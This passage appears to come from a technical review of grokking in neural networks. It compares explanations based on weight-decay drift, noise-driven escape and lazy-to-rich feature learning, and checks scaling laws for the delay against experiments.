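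As in the regression model of Li and Goldenfeld, the data constrain only $n$ of the $d$ directions in weight space. The fit converges in those directions at a speed set by the data. Only weight decay acts in the other directions, where it multiplies the random starting weights by $1-\eta\gamma$ at each step. These weights make predictions on new examples inaccurate until they decay.

In their main experiment, Xu and colleagues used 100 examples, 1,000 weights, $\eta=1$ and $\gamma=0.0001$. For these settings, their bounds imply that the training error falls below 0.01 within about 1,500 steps, while the test error stays above 0.01 for at least 12,000. A direct calculation of the decay shows the test error reaching 0.01 after about 23,000 steps. The measured times varied with the settings as the bounds predict.

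The experiment clearly shows a delay but involves little learning. The inputs are so small that the correct outputs have a variance of only 0.001, a tenth of the error threshold, so a model that always answered zero would also pass the test. The 23,000 steps are needed to remove the random starting weights. The theorem also covers targets with larger outputs if the training set is large enough.

Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, obtained a delay in linear regression without weight decay. Their model has fewer weights than examples, so the data determine every direction, but some only weakly. If the inputs in the training set vary little along some direction, an error there adds little to the training loss and produces only a small gradient. New inputs vary equally in all directions, so the same error counts fully in the test loss. The training loss therefore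 falls below any given threshold first. For a strict threshold, the gap is approximately

$$\Delta t \approx \frac{\ln\!\big[1/(1-\sqrt{d/n})\big]}{2\eta\,(1-\sqrt{d/n})^2}$$

steps. At $\eta=0.01$, this is about 700 steps with half as many weights as examples and 56,000 with nine tenths as many. With more weights than examples, the test loss never reaches zero, because the leftover starting weights never fade.

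Levi and colleagues call the sudden rise in accuracy an artefact. They count a prediction as correct if its error is below a threshold, so accuracy rises sharply when the test loss falls below that threshold, although nothing special happens to the model at that moment. This criticism applies less to Nanda and colleagues' run, where the test loss itself dropped late.

Grokking does not require noise, and it does not require feature learning either, because it occurs in linear models, whose features are fixed. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (Pracher, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) points out that a delay proportional to $1/(\eta\gamma)$ therefore cannot show whether a network's features are changing.

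Gromov, Levi and colleagues, and Kumar and colleagues all report regression runs that grok without weight decay. This seems to contradict Boursier and colleagues, who write that, to their knowledge, grokking in regression requires it. Both can be right if they mean different things by "fitting the data". At exactly zero training loss, gradient descent without weight decay stops, so the network can't improve afterwards. In practice, researchers treat a network as having fitted its data once its accuracy is high or its error is small, and the network can still learn from the loss that remains.

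Gromov explains grokking in this way, suggesting that beyond some point the network can lower its training loss further only by learning the right features. Gning and Dohmatob similarly find delays at $\gamma=0$ in their classifier when the useful feature is weak. Their model also contains a product $uv$, and any initial imbalance between the two factors decays at rate $2\gamma$, as in the two-weight network.

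### Disturbances that remain in full-batch runs

Defenders of a noise-based explanation can reply that full-batch gradient descent, unlike gradient flow, takes steps of finite size, which can increase the loss if they are too large.

The two-weight network shows this too. Near $uv=1$, the curvature of the loss across the valley is $V$, so gradient descent overshoots by more each time if $\eta>2/V$. At $V=16$ the limit is 0.125. Without weight decay, each step multiplies the imbalance $u^2-v^2$ by exactly

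$$1-\eta^2(uv-1)^2.$$

With small steps, $uv$ settles at 1 before this factor has much effect. With $\eta=0.15$ and the same start, $uv$ oscillates around 1, and the training loss rises from 0.5 to 3.4 before it falls. After about ten steps the network settles at a flatter solution, with $u^2\approx9$ instead of 16. It has moved towards the correct table without noise or weight decay. A full-batch run with large steps could cross a real barrier in the same way.

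Adaptive optimisers can produce larger instabilities. Gromov describes earlier work by Thilak and colleagues on Adam without regularisation, in which generalisation followed a "slingshot", a sudden spike in the training loss. They could turn both the slingshots and the grokking on and off by adjusting a small constant in Adam's formula. This is good evidence that instabilities cause some full-batch transitions. But instabilities cannot be necessary in general, because Gromov's network grokked under plain gradient descent with a training loss that fell almost monotonically, and the theorems for gradient flow allow no overshooting.

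Such instabilities also differ from thermal noise. They recur exactly when a run is repeated from the same starting point, they do not weaken as the batch grows, and they cannot be described by a temperature. Even when they carry a network over a barrier, the Arrhenius law is no reason to expect a waiting time exponential in $B/\eta$.

Rounding error is closer to real noise but very weak. In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding shifts a weight of size 1 by at most about $6\times10^{-8}$ per step. If these shifts were independent, at $\eta=0.001$ they would act like a temperature of roughly $10^{-12}$, enough to cross barriers of about $10^{-11}$ in a realistic time. This estimate is most reliable for plain gradient descent, because Adam could amplify rounding errors in the gradient when the true gradient is tiny.

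The clearest known effect of rounding is to prevent grokking. Prieto and colleagues, cited by Xu and colleagues, argue that networks fail to grok without regularisation because of floating-point errors in the softmax, the function that turns a classifier's outputs into probabilities. When a network becomes very confident, the computer can round the probability of the right answer to exactly 1. The computed loss is then zero although the true loss is not, and learning can stall. A failure to grok without weight decay may come from rounding, so it does not prove that weight decay is needed in principle.

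### What is left for noise to do

Noise may still change the timing of a transition that would happen without it. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) accepts that full-batch networks grok, but claims that under SGD the order of the training batches is a major contributor to the delay. In its account, the consistent part of the gradient slowly wears down the boundary of the memorising region until the noise from batch order can break through. It also reports that removing the incoherence of the ordering can eliminate the delay. This would be the opposite of what Ersoy and Wiesner predict, since in their theory less noise means a longer delay.

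Chan and colleagues found that strong injected noise made networks trained with Adam generalise earlier, so whether noise speeds up or delays generalisation may depend on its type and strength.

The deterministic examples refute the claim that grokking needs noise, but some training transitions could still be activated escapes. In the deep linear networks of Ziyin and Ueda, the zero-weight state stays a local minimum at every positive $\gamma$, so full-batch training with small steps could never leave it once it had settled there. If SGD did leave, its noise would have to be responsible.

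An experimenter could use the same reasoning to test ordinary grokking directly, by copying a network during its plateau and training some copies with minibatches and others with full batches, at the same learning rate and weight decay. If both sets generalise at about the same time, noise plays little part in that transition. If only the minibatch copies ever generalise, that is strong evidence for escape, regardless of what happens in Gromov's network.

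## The change from fixed to learned features

Gromov's network grokked without batch noise or weight decay, so neither can be the general reason for late generalisation. Kumar and colleagues explain it through the network's features, the internal quantities it uses to compute its answers. In their account, the network first fits the training data with whatever features its random starting weights provide, a stage called lazy training. These features suit the task poorly, so the fit doesn't carry over to new examples. The features improve more slowly, in a stage called rich training, and the network generalises once they are good enough.

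### A network whose weights barely move

If the weights stay close to their starting values $w_0$, the output is approximately

$$f(w,x) \approx f(w_0,x) + \nabla_w f(w_0,x)\cdot(w-w_0).$$

This can be a complicated function of the input $x$, but it is linear in the weights. Training then amounts to linear regression, with the entries of the gradient $\nabla_w f(w_0,x)$ as fixed features. The neural tangent kernel compares two inputs by these features:

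$$K(x,x') = \nabla_w f(w_0,x)\cdot\nabla_w f(w_0,x').$$

It measures how much a training step that corrects the output at $x'$ also changes the output at $x$.

With squared error, the kernel determines the whole course of lazy training. Its eigenvectors are patterns across the training examples, and the network learns each pattern independently of the others. Let $y_j$ be the part of the labels that follows pattern $j$, and $\Lambda_j$ the pattern's eigenvalue. If the output starts at zero, the error in that part shrinks as $e^{-\Lambda_j t}$, and by the end the weights have moved a squared distance of

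$$|w-w_0|^2 = \sum_j \frac{y_j^2}{\Lambda_j}.$$

The smaller a pattern's eigenvalue, the longer the pattern takes to learn and the further the weights must move. Kumar and colleagues point out that when the labels depend mainly on patterns with small eigenvalues, the weights can move so far during lazy training that the linear approximation fails and the features start to change.

### Output scaling and the distance to travel

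Multiplying the network's output by a constant $\alpha$ multiplies the kernel by $\alpha^2$ and divides the distance by $\alpha$. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) concludes that for large $\alpha$ the network trains almost exactly like its linear approximation. Kumar and colleagues also divide the learning rate by $\alpha^2$, so that the outputs initially change at the same speed for any $\alpha$.

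A model with two weights shows the effect. Both weights start at 1, and the output is

$$f = \alpha\,\big[(w_1^2-1)\,x_1 + (w_2^2-1)\,x_2\big],$$

which starts at zero. The true rule is $y=x_1$. The only training example is $x=(1,\,0.5)$ with label 1, so the second input is a distraction that happens to be present. Gradient flow on the squared error keeps $w_2=\sqrt{w_1}$, and training stops when the output reaches 1:

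| Output scale $\alpha$ | Final $w_1$ | Final $w_2$ | Distance travelled | Output for $x=(0,1)$, where 0 is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.004 | 1.002 | 0.0045 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1.35 | 1.16 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 0.01 | 9.8 | 3.1 | 9.1 | 0.09 |

All three models fit the training example perfectly. At $\alpha=100$ the weights hardly move, and the model relies on each input in proportion to its size in the example. At $\alpha=0.01$ the weights have to grow a lot. Larger weights grow faster, so those on the useful input outgrow the others, and by the end of training the kernel gives that input about ten times as much weight as the other. The linear formula correctly predicts a distance of 0.0045 at $\alpha=100$, but at $\alpha=0.01$ it predicts 45, which is five times the actual distance.

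Larger starting weights and smaller labels also make a network lazier. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, combine these effects into one ratio, the size of the initial weights relative to the target, and describe grokking as a special case of bad initialisation. The two-weight model doesn't reproduce grokking's delay, because its weights stop changing as soon as it fits its example. For a network to grok, it must start lazy, and something must keep changing its weights after it fits the training data.

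### Three conditions for grokking

Kumar and colleagues expect grokking when the patterns with the largest eigenvalues match the task poorly, when there is enough data to learn the rule eventually but not immediately, and when training starts in the lazy regime. They test these conditions on a regression problem in which the label is half the square of the input's component along a hidden direction. Each hidden neuron applies $h+\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}h^2$, and the network's output is the scaled average of the neurons, with no trainable output weights.

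For $d$ inputs, the initial kernel has eigenvalue $1/d$ for linear functions. The paper's appendix derives an eigenvalue of $2\epsilon^2/d^2$ for most quadratic ones. With $d=100$ and $\epsilon=1$, these are 0.01 and 0.0002, so a lazy network would learn linear functions fifty times faster than quadratic ones, although the rule has no linear part. It would also need about $d^2/(2\epsilon^2)=5{,}000$ examples to learn the rule, whereas a network that adapts its features needs a number closer to $d$. Grokking should occur when the number of training examples is between these two values.

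The experiments used plain gradient descent without weight decay and followed this pattern. With 50 training examples, the network fitted them but did worse than chance on new inputs. With 120, it grokked, and with 500, the training and test losses fell together. In a grokking run, the test loss first rose because the network was fitting the labels with a linear function. After 1,000 to 2,000 epochs, the neurons began to align with the hidden direction and the test loss fell. The squared weight norm grew, as in Gromov's network.

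To test the first condition, Kumar and colleagues replaced the labels with individual eigenvectors of the initial kernel. The network learned the top eigenvector without a delay, grokked on the 70th and never generalised on the 100th. Reducing $\epsilon$, which makes the starting features worse, lengthened the delay but lowered the final test loss, because the network had to learn better features.

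They also obtained grokking without weight decay on addition modulo 23, with 100 hidden neurons and 90% of the addition table as training data. In one such run, training accuracy became perfect after about 2,000 epochs and test accuracy after 3,000 to 4,000. This delay is short compared with the one in Nanda and colleagues' transformer. The network could keep learning because the training loss was still about 0.06 when training accuracy reached 100%.

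Increasing the output scale $\alpha$ steadily lengthened the delay on the regression problem. On handwritten digits, where other researchers had induced grokking with large starting weights, setting $\alpha=0.0001$ removed the delay with the starting weights unchanged. Setting $\alpha=0.15$ removed the delay in the transformer of Nanda and colleagues.

### Is the output scale a clean control?

The transformer result is weaker evidence than the regression result. Dividing the learning rate by $\alpha^2$ keeps the initial speed constant for squared error and plain gradient descent, but that transformer used cross-entropy and AdamW. Adam rescales the gradient in a way that largely cancels $\alpha$, so the division mainly changes the learning rate. Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition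 modulo 113 with and without this division. Larger scales delayed generalisation when the learning rate was divided by $\alpha^2$, but smaller scales delayed it when the learning rate was fixed.

If Kumar and colleagues used their usual rule on the transformer, setting $\alpha=0.15$ raised the learning rate 44-fold. The same problem affects their experiment on weight decay. A transformer with $\alpha=0.5$ and $\gamma=1$ grokked after a long delay. Raising $\gamma$ to 5 removed the delay, and then raising $\alpha$ to 1.4 brought it back. They conclude that laziness and weight decay compete. Under the rule, however, raising $\alpha$ to 1.4 would also cut the learning rate about eightfold. The shrinkage per step, $\eta\gamma$, would then be lower than in the first run, which alone could restore the delay.

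The transformer also left the lazy regime early, as its loss soon departed from that of its linear approximation, but it still grokked later. Kumar and colleagues accept this and call the change from lazy to rich training a sufficient but not necessary mechanism for grokking. *Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by measuring the final layer separately from the rest of the network. On modular addition, permutations and a parity task, the internal features improved gradually from early in training, while the final layer fitted the training examples faster. The paper also identifies an earlier example of grokking on handwritten digits as an artefact of an unusual training set-up that first damaged the features. These findings support slow feature learning but not a sudden switch from fixed to changing features.

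Experiments that change the features during training give more direct evidence. In *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on 20% of the addition table modulo 117, periodically rescaling the weights to keep their norm roughly constant. At a low learning rate, the network memorised the training examples but did not generalise. Raising the rate to 0.01 changed the pattern of active neurons and led the network to generalise, even after several hundred thousand steps at the low rate. Raising it to 0.001 had neither effect. Larger steps were therefore enough to end the delay without smaller weights. They would also increase any batch noise, so the experiment does not rule out escape over a barrier. Changing the features is also not enough on its own. When Lyle and colleagues added layer normalisation, networks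 with rescaled weights failed to generalise without weight decay on the normalisation layers' scale parameters.

### How weight decay keeps the features changing

Weight decay gives the features a lasting signal by preventing an exact fit. Suppose one output weight $v$ multiplies a fixed feature of strength $h$ to produce a label $y$. Minimising $\tfrac12(y-hv)^2+\tfrac{\gamma}{2}v^2$ leaves an error of

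$$y-hv = \frac{\gamma}{h^2+\gamma}\,y.$$

With $h=y=1$ and $\gamma=0.0002$, the error is about 0.0002. It is tiny, but it persists, and it depends on the labels.

In Tian's theory, this remainder drives the hidden neurons towards useful features. While the output layer fits the labels, the gradient at the hidden layer first grows and then settles at a value roughly proportional to $\gamma$. In the limit of infinite width, the settled gradient vanishes and the network stays in the lazy regime.

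Tian trained networks with 2,048 hidden neurons on 40% of the addition table modulo 71, using 15 random seeds. The networks grokked with $\gamma=0.0002$ but not with $\gamma=0$. Starting the output layer at exactly zero makes the first gradients carry information about the labels instead of random noise. This sped up feature learning, by up to ten times in deeper networks. According to the theory, on the order of $M\ln M$ examples are enough to preserve the wave-shaped features for addition modulo $M$, so the share of the table required falls as $M$ grows. The boundary in the experiments fell in the same way.

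Tian suggests that grokking can occur without weight decay because plain gradient descent takes longer to fit the output layer, which gives the hidden layer time to collect a signal. This may be true of Kumar and colleagues' modular addition network, but it cannot explain their regression network, which has no trainable output layer. There, the signal must come from labels that the hidden neurons have not yet fitted.

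Pracher and colleagues develop the same idea in terms of the kernel. For a two-layer network without bias terms, trained with squared error, the fraction of each pattern that remains unlearned after the initial fit is

$$\frac{2\gamma}{\Lambda+2\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is the weight decay divided by the constant in front of the squared error. If $\gamma=0.01$, the network misses 2% of a pattern with $\Lambda=1$ but half of one with $\Lambda=0.02$. The remaining error is therefore concentrated, in relative terms, in patterns that the current features represent badly. It also changes the kernel. For a single pattern that matters to the task, the eigenvalue follows

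$$\frac{d\Lambda}{dt} = 2\gamma\left(\frac{a\,y}{\Lambda+2\gamma}-\Lambda\right),$$

where $a$ measures how strongly the error feeds back into the features. The first term is growth driven by the error, and the second is the shrinkage caused by weight decay.

When $\gamma$ is small, $\Lambda^2$ approaches $ay$ exponentially, at a rate of $4\gamma$. The features therefore improve on a time scale of $1/\gamma$, which explains a long delay. But $\Lambda^2$ grows fastest at the beginning, so the equation produces no plateau or sudden change. Pracher and colleagues attribute the jump in accuracy to the test examples. Each example switches to the right answer when $\Lambda$ passes its own threshold, and accuracy jumps if many thresholds lie close together.

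Their theory assumes that $a$ is positive and nearly constant, and that the pattern does not mix with others. The evidence for the theory's components is better than the evidence for the equation itself. In a network trained on addition modulo 97, wave patterns in the kernel kept strengthening between steps 3,000 and 20,000, mostly after training accuracy had levelled off. Pracher and colleagues also trained 7,560 networks on addition modulo 23 with different learning rates and weight decays. The equation's curve followed the boundary between memorising and grokking, but only with fitted values that are hard to take literally. The pattern's fitted starting strength was 0.9282 and the threshold was 0.9285, so the pattern had to grow by only 0.03%, and the fit needed an extra factor of 25 in the time. They treat these numbers as effective coordinates, not as measurements of the kernel.

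Their intervention is more informative. They trained 40 pairs of networks on half of the addition table modulo 97. The two networks in each pair had the same starting weights and data. For the first 3,000 of 30,000 steps, one of them had an extra penalty that pulled its kernel towards the kernel of a separately trained teacher network. After that, both trained on the same objective. Test accuracy reached 50% after an average of 13,528 steps with the early penalty and 20,200 without it.

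Better early features therefore led to earlier generalisation, even though it still came long after the penalty had ended. But the teacher's kernel shows which answers are close to one another, information about the rule that the labels give only indirectly. The comparison networks had no penalty, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the right kernel structure from that of any other early push on the hidden weights. It also does not test whether weight decay normally produces the improvement.

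### Feature learning and equilibrium

The regression experiments of Kumar and colleagues are good evidence that grokking can be purely dynamical. They used no batch noise and no weight decay, so there is no temperature and no Gibbs distribution for the weights to approach. The equation of Pracher and colleagues has only one steady state with $\Lambda\ge0$, and $\Lambda$ moves towards it without crossing a barrier. The lazy solution is not metastable in that theory, because it is not a steady state once the features can change.

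This affects the comparison Cullen and colleagues make between memorising and generalising solutions. Their memorising solution is an equilibrium because they hold the first layer fixed. In a network that trains both layers, the weights may pass that solution slowly rather than settle there.

A change of features can still mark an equilibrium transition, as it does in the theory of Rubin and colleagues. The runs with 50, 120 and 500 examples may reflect such a transition, since training on 50 examples never led to generalisation. An equilibrium theory could then predict whether a network learns the features, while the dynamics would determine how long it takes. The experiments don't establish this, because each network started from random weights and trained without noise, so its final state could depend on the path it took during training.

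In one of Tian's experiments, the solution depended on the learning rate. A network trained with Adam on 20% of the addition table modulo 127 learned the wave-shaped features at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002, but memorised the data at 0.005. The memorising solution had a higher value of the energy function that the hidden neurons climb, and the smaller steps kept the network on the lower, generalising peak. If that energy determines which state is favoured, the generalising network was metastable, whereas the usual escape account of grokking treats the memorising network as metastable.

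Linear models with fixed features can also grok, so researchers who attribute delayed generalization to a change in features have to measure the features during training or intervene on them, as Pracher and colleagues and Lyle and colleagues did.

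## How the delay depends on weight decay, learning rate and batch size

The competing views predict different changes in the grokking delay when an experimenter varies one setting and holds the others fixed.

| View | Delay in training steps | Doubling $B$ | Halving $\eta$ | Doubling $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activated escape under SGD noise | $\frac{\tau_0}{\eta}e^{kB/\eta}$, so its logarithm is roughly linear in $B/\eta$ | Much longer | More than twice as long | Depends on how weight decay changes the barrier |
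| Drift driven by weight decay | $\frac{1}{2\eta\gamma}\ln\frac{V_{\text{mem}}}{V_{\text{post}}}$ | No change | Twice as long | Half as long |
| Equilibrium transition alone | No prediction | May move the boundary between generalising and failing | May move the boundary | May move the boundary |

Here $k$ depends on the height of the barrier and the strength of the gradient noise, and $V_{\text{mem}}$ and $V_{\text{post}}$ are the squared weight norms at memorisation and after generalisation. Varying the batch size is the best way to distinguish the two explanations. If a barrier is five times the temperature, doubling $B$ makes the wait to cross it about 150 times as long. If the delay is instead caused by a drift, doubling $B$ doesn't change it. Under Adam, the temperature falls only as $1/\sqrt B$, so the same change in temperature requires quadrupling the batch. Most experiments, however,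 vary weight decay or the learning rate.

### The norm-contraction law

Suppose a network has fitted its training data so well that the gradient is negligible. Weight decay then multiplies every weight by $1-\eta\gamma$ at each step, and the squared norm $V$ by $(1-\eta\gamma)^2\approx e^{-2\eta\gamma}$. If the network generalises once $V$ has fallen from $V_{\text{mem}}$ to $V_{\text{post}}$, the delay is

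$$\Delta t = \frac{1}{2\eta\gamma}\ln\frac{V_{\text{mem}}}{V_{\text{post}}}.$$

At $\eta=0.001$ and $\gamma=1$, a tenfold fall in $V$ takes about 1,150 steps.

In reality, the gradient opposes weight decay as soon as the decay starts to worsen the fit, which slows the contraction. In the two-weight network used to show how a drift can cause grokking, $V$ fell from 16.1 to 6.2 in 500 units of time, close to the 475 the law predicts. The full fall from 16.1 to 2.02 took 2,000 units instead of about 1,040, because no solution that fits the data has $V$ below 2. The law works best while the norm is far above the smallest norm that can fit the data.

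Batch noise also slows the contraction, by adding random movement to the weights. For SGD with $d$ weights and gradient variance $c$ per weight, this movement balances weight decay at

$$V_\infty \approx \frac{\eta\, c\, d}{2\gamma B}.$$

If this floor is half of $V_{\text{post}}$, a tenfold fall takes 28% longer. Smaller batches can therefore lengthen a drift, although they shorten an activated escape. *A Stochastic–Geometric Theory of Scaling Laws in Grokking*, a 2026 theory paper, derives a similar noise term in the squared norm, proportional to $\eta/\gamma$. In that theory, batch size has only a weak effect because it enters through the optimiser's rescaling of the gradient.

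### A tenfold sweep of weight decay

In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer transformers on half of the addition table modulo 97, using AdamW with $\eta=0.001$, batches of 512 and ten seeds for each weight decay $\gamma$. The mean grokking time fell only sixfold, from 12,700 steps at $\gamma=0.1$ to 2,100 at $\gamma=1$. But these times are measured from the start of training, so they include memorisation. The memorisation times below are approximate and derived from the paper's norm-adjusted delays.

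| $\gamma$ | Grokking time | Memorisation time | Delay | $V_{\text{mem}}$ | $V_{\text{post}}$ | Delay from the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12,700 | 575 | 12,100 | 13,419 | 1,942 | 9,700 |
| 0.3 | 4,900 | 710 | 4,190 | 10,272 | 970 | 3,930 |
| 0.5 | 3,150 | 1,000 | 2,150 | 6,225 | 568 | 2,390 |
| 1.0 | 2,100 | 1,110 | 990 | 2,648 | 266 | 1,150 |

The delay itself changed twelvefold, and the law predicts it to within about 20% at every setting without a fitted constant. Truong and colleagues attribute the sixfold change, which is smaller than the expected tenfold, to differences in the norm ratio. However, these differences lower the expected factor only from 10 to about 8.4. Memorisation time accounts for most of the remaining difference.

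The sweep is also evidence against one version of the escape view. In Ersoy and Wiesner's single-feature model, stronger weight decay raises the barrier, so it should lengthen the delay.

The close match partly reflects two errors that cancel. Truong and colleagues fitted a contraction rate of about $1.4\eta\gamma$ for $V$ at $\gamma=1$, compared it with $\eta\gamma$, and concluded that AdamW speeds up the contraction. But pure weight decay shrinks $V$ at $2\eta\gamma$, so the fitted rate is 30% slower. At that rate, with any positive floor, $V$ would still be at least a quarter of $V_{\text{mem}}$ after 1,000 steps, whereas $V_{\text{post}}$ is only a tenth of $V_{\text{mem}}$. The law overestimates how fast the norm falls, and because $V_{\text{post}}$ is measured after the transition, it also overestimates how far the norm falls.

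The law underestimates the differences between tasks. At $\gamma=1$, multiplication modulo 97 had a delay of 3,320 steps, 3.5 times as long as addition in a matching set of runs. The law gives 1,600 steps for multiplication and 1,320 for addition, a factor of only 1.2. Raising the modulus for addition from 53 to 127 shortened the delay by a factor of 3.6, while the law gives a factor of 1.7. The experiments therefore support the dependence on $\gamma$ much better than the dependence on the norm ratio.

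### Predicting the delay in advance

A prediction needs a norm threshold $V_\star$ that is known before the network generalises. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, estimate it from runs at one setting, along with a correction $\kappa$ to the contraction rate:

$$\Delta t \approx \frac{1}{2\kappa\eta\gamma}\ln\frac{V_{\text{mem}}}{V_\star}.$$

They then predicted the delays of 26 other runs with different learning rates, weight decays or moduli. The delays covered a 41-fold range, and the mean error was 17.7%. Repeated runs at the same setting differ by about 20%, so a better formula could hardly improve on this. The error rose to 23.3% over 46 runs that included other architectures and tasks. The correction $\kappa$ was about 0.24 for the one-layer transformer but ranged from 0.18 to 0.37 across architectures, and the paper gives no theory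 for its value.

With $\kappa=0.24$, $V$ contracts at $0.48\eta\gamma$, about a third of the rate in the earlier paper. The earlier paper measures how quickly $V$ approaches a floor, while the later one fits a straight line to $\ln V$ over the delay, which gives a lower rate if there is a floor. But for this to explain the whole difference over a delay of 1,000 steps at $\eta\gamma=0.001$, the floor would have to be about half of $V_{\text{mem}}$, far above the $V_{\text{post}}$ of the earlier runs.

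Contraction alone also cannot explain why the answers improve. In a network where scaling all the weights only scales the outputs, uniform shrinkage leaves the highest-scoring answer unchanged, so the weights have to change direction too. Truong and colleagues found that by the time the network generalised, the weights had turned about 47° from their direction at memorisation. When they froze the weight norm or removed weight decay at memorisation, the angle stayed near 12° and none of the six runs grokked, whereas all three runs without these changes did.

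### A critical norm that is not a threshold

A later paper from the same group, *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026), qualifies that result. They trained small fully connected networks on modular addition with full-batch AdamW. With weight decay $\gamma=3$, the weight norm $\sqrt V$ at generalisation was 48.9, 48.7 and 49.1 over a tenfold range of learning rates, although the time to generalise changed sevenfold. The norm therefore seems to have a threshold that the network must cross to generalise, but the threshold depends on weight decay, rising to about 55 at $\gamma=1$ and 63 at $\gamma=0.3$.

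To test whether the norm was really a threshold, they rescaled the weights after every step to hold it at a chosen value. The networks generalised at every norm they tried in the main experiment, addition modulo 59 with $\gamma=1$. At $\eta=0.001$ the median times were:

| Norm held at | Median steps to generalise |
|---|---|
| 46.4 | 1,492 |
| 54.6 | 4,077 |
| 62.8 | 13,426 |
| 71.0 | 27,925 |

A few runs at the highest norm had not generalised when training stopped at 30,000 steps, so the last figure is slightly too low. A large norm delays generalisation without preventing it, and the six frozen runs in the earlier paper may have ended before they could generalise.

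The delay grew exponentially with the weight norm, up to about 25% above the critical norm. These runs used full batches and so had no minibatch noise, which means an exponential delay is not in itself evidence of activated escape. One possible cause is that larger weights make the network more confident, which leaves a smaller training loss to drive learning, although Adam partly compensates for small gradients.

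The rescaling also undid the uniform shrinkage from weight decay at every step, so the gradient must have turned the weights towards the generalising solution. Under these conditions, the delay did not scale as $1/\eta$. Raising the learning rate eightfold shortened it about threefold at the critical norm and less than twofold at the highest norm. In ordinary runs, weight decay seems to control the delay by bringing the weights to norms at which the gradient can reach the generalising solution quickly.

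### The full-batch clock

For linear models, Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, derived an exact full-batch law that includes momentum. Let $\beta$ be the fraction of the previous step that the optimiser adds to the next one. If weight decay is part of the gradient, its pull builds up through the momentum, and the time for the slow directions to decay is approximately proportional to

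$$\frac{1-\beta}{\eta\gamma}.$$

Momentum with $\beta=0.9$ makes the delay ten times shorter, unless the optimiser applies weight decay separately from the momentum. The delay is then proportional to $1/(\eta\gamma)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\gamma$ is the weight decay.

Kim tested this on a nonlinear network learning addition modulo 17, at 27 combinations of $\eta$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$. Among the runs that reached 90% test accuracy, the time to reach it scaled as $((1-\beta)/(\eta\gamma))^{1.01}$, though all of these runs used the same starting weights and training data. The linear theory leaves out minibatch noise and feature learning. The network's features did change during training, so the close match in scaling does not show that the theory fully describes the network's behavior.

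The full-batch sweep in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* also supports the inverse dependence on $\gamma$. Under SGD with momentum, the mean delays were 220,000, 45,333 and 25,333 steps at $\gamma=0.0001$, 0.0005 and 0.001, so the product of delay and weight decay was roughly constant, at 22, 23 and 25. The absolute time fits less well. In one run at $\gamma=0.001$, the norm fell about ninefold between the start of training and generalisation. If weight decay acted through the momentum, Kim's clock gives about 7,400 steps for that fall, but the delay was 26,000. Resistance from the gradient would lengthen the delay without changing how it scales with $\gamma$.

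### Why the fitted exponents disagree

*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (Kataria, 2026) reports a much larger sweep of 384 networks, trained on modular addition and division with full-batch AdamW. Over the 297 runs that grokked, the time to generalise scaled as $\eta^{-0.50}\gamma^{-0.64}$. This is a weaker dependence on learning rate $\eta$ and weight decay $\gamma$ than in the drift law, where both exponents are −1.

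| Experiment | Time measured | Exponent for $\eta$ | Exponent for $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truong and colleagues, norm-separation sweeps | From the start of training | −1.6 | −0.78 |
| Same $\gamma$ sweep, without memorisation time | Delay | – | −1.09 |
| Truong and colleagues, first-passage runs | Delay | −1.02 | −1.26 |
| *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, SGD runs | Delay | – | −0.94 |
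| Kataria | From the start of training | −0.50 | −0.64 |

The exponents for the norm-separation sweeps and the SGD runs come from the two ends of each sweep.

Memorisation time explains part of the difference. Suppose a network memorises in 300 steps and generalises when its norm has fallen to 0.42 of its value at memorisation, the median ratio Kataria measured in a smaller sample. Raising $\eta\gamma$ from 0.0001 to 0.001 then cuts the total time from about 9,000 steps to 1,170, an exponent of −0.89. A further rise to 0.01 cuts it only to about 390, an exponent of −0.48, although the delay still follows the drift law exactly. Kataria's sweep reached $\eta\gamma=0.09$, where weight decay alone shrinks a weight by a factor of $e$ in 11 steps, so contraction is unlikely to be the slowest process there.

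The fit also leaves out 59 runs that had not generalised after 150,000 steps. These failures were most common at the weakest weight decay, where fewer than 60% of the networks generalised. Omitting them makes networks with weak weight decay appear to generalise sooner than they do, which moves the fitted exponent even closer to zero. Kataria's result is therefore a useful summary of total training time, but a poor test of the drift law.

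### Why too much weight decay stops grokking

A network can't grok if weight decay prevents it from memorising. In the two-weight network, let both weights be equal and let $s$ be their product, which should be 1. The penalised loss is

$$\tfrac12(1-s)^2+\gamma s,$$

which is lowest at $s=1-\gamma$. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the best fit shrinks to zero, and beyond that point the network does best by setting both weights to zero. In deeper linear networks, the learned state can disappear abruptly instead.

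The SGD sweep has such a cliff between $\gamma=0.001$, where the delay was shortest, and 0.002, where no network reached 99% training accuracy within 60,000 steps. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) found a similar pattern in networks with about 12,000 weights that learned addition modulo 10. The share of runs that grokked was 20% without weight decay, 27% at $\gamma=0.01$, 90% at 0.1 and zero at 1. The networks at $\gamma=1$ did not simply learn the rule without a delay, since their best accuracy on held-out examples averaged 2%.

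The limit depends strongly on the optimiser. At $\eta=0.001$ and $\gamma=1$, SGD drove the weights almost to zero in the norm-separation experiments, while AdamW memorised and later generalised. AdamW enlarges small gradients but leaves weight decay unchanged, so gradient updates can offset much stronger weight decay. But at $\gamma=2$, only three of ten AdamW networks grokked. The squared norm was about 600 both at memorisation and afterwards, so there was no contraction from which the law could predict a delay.

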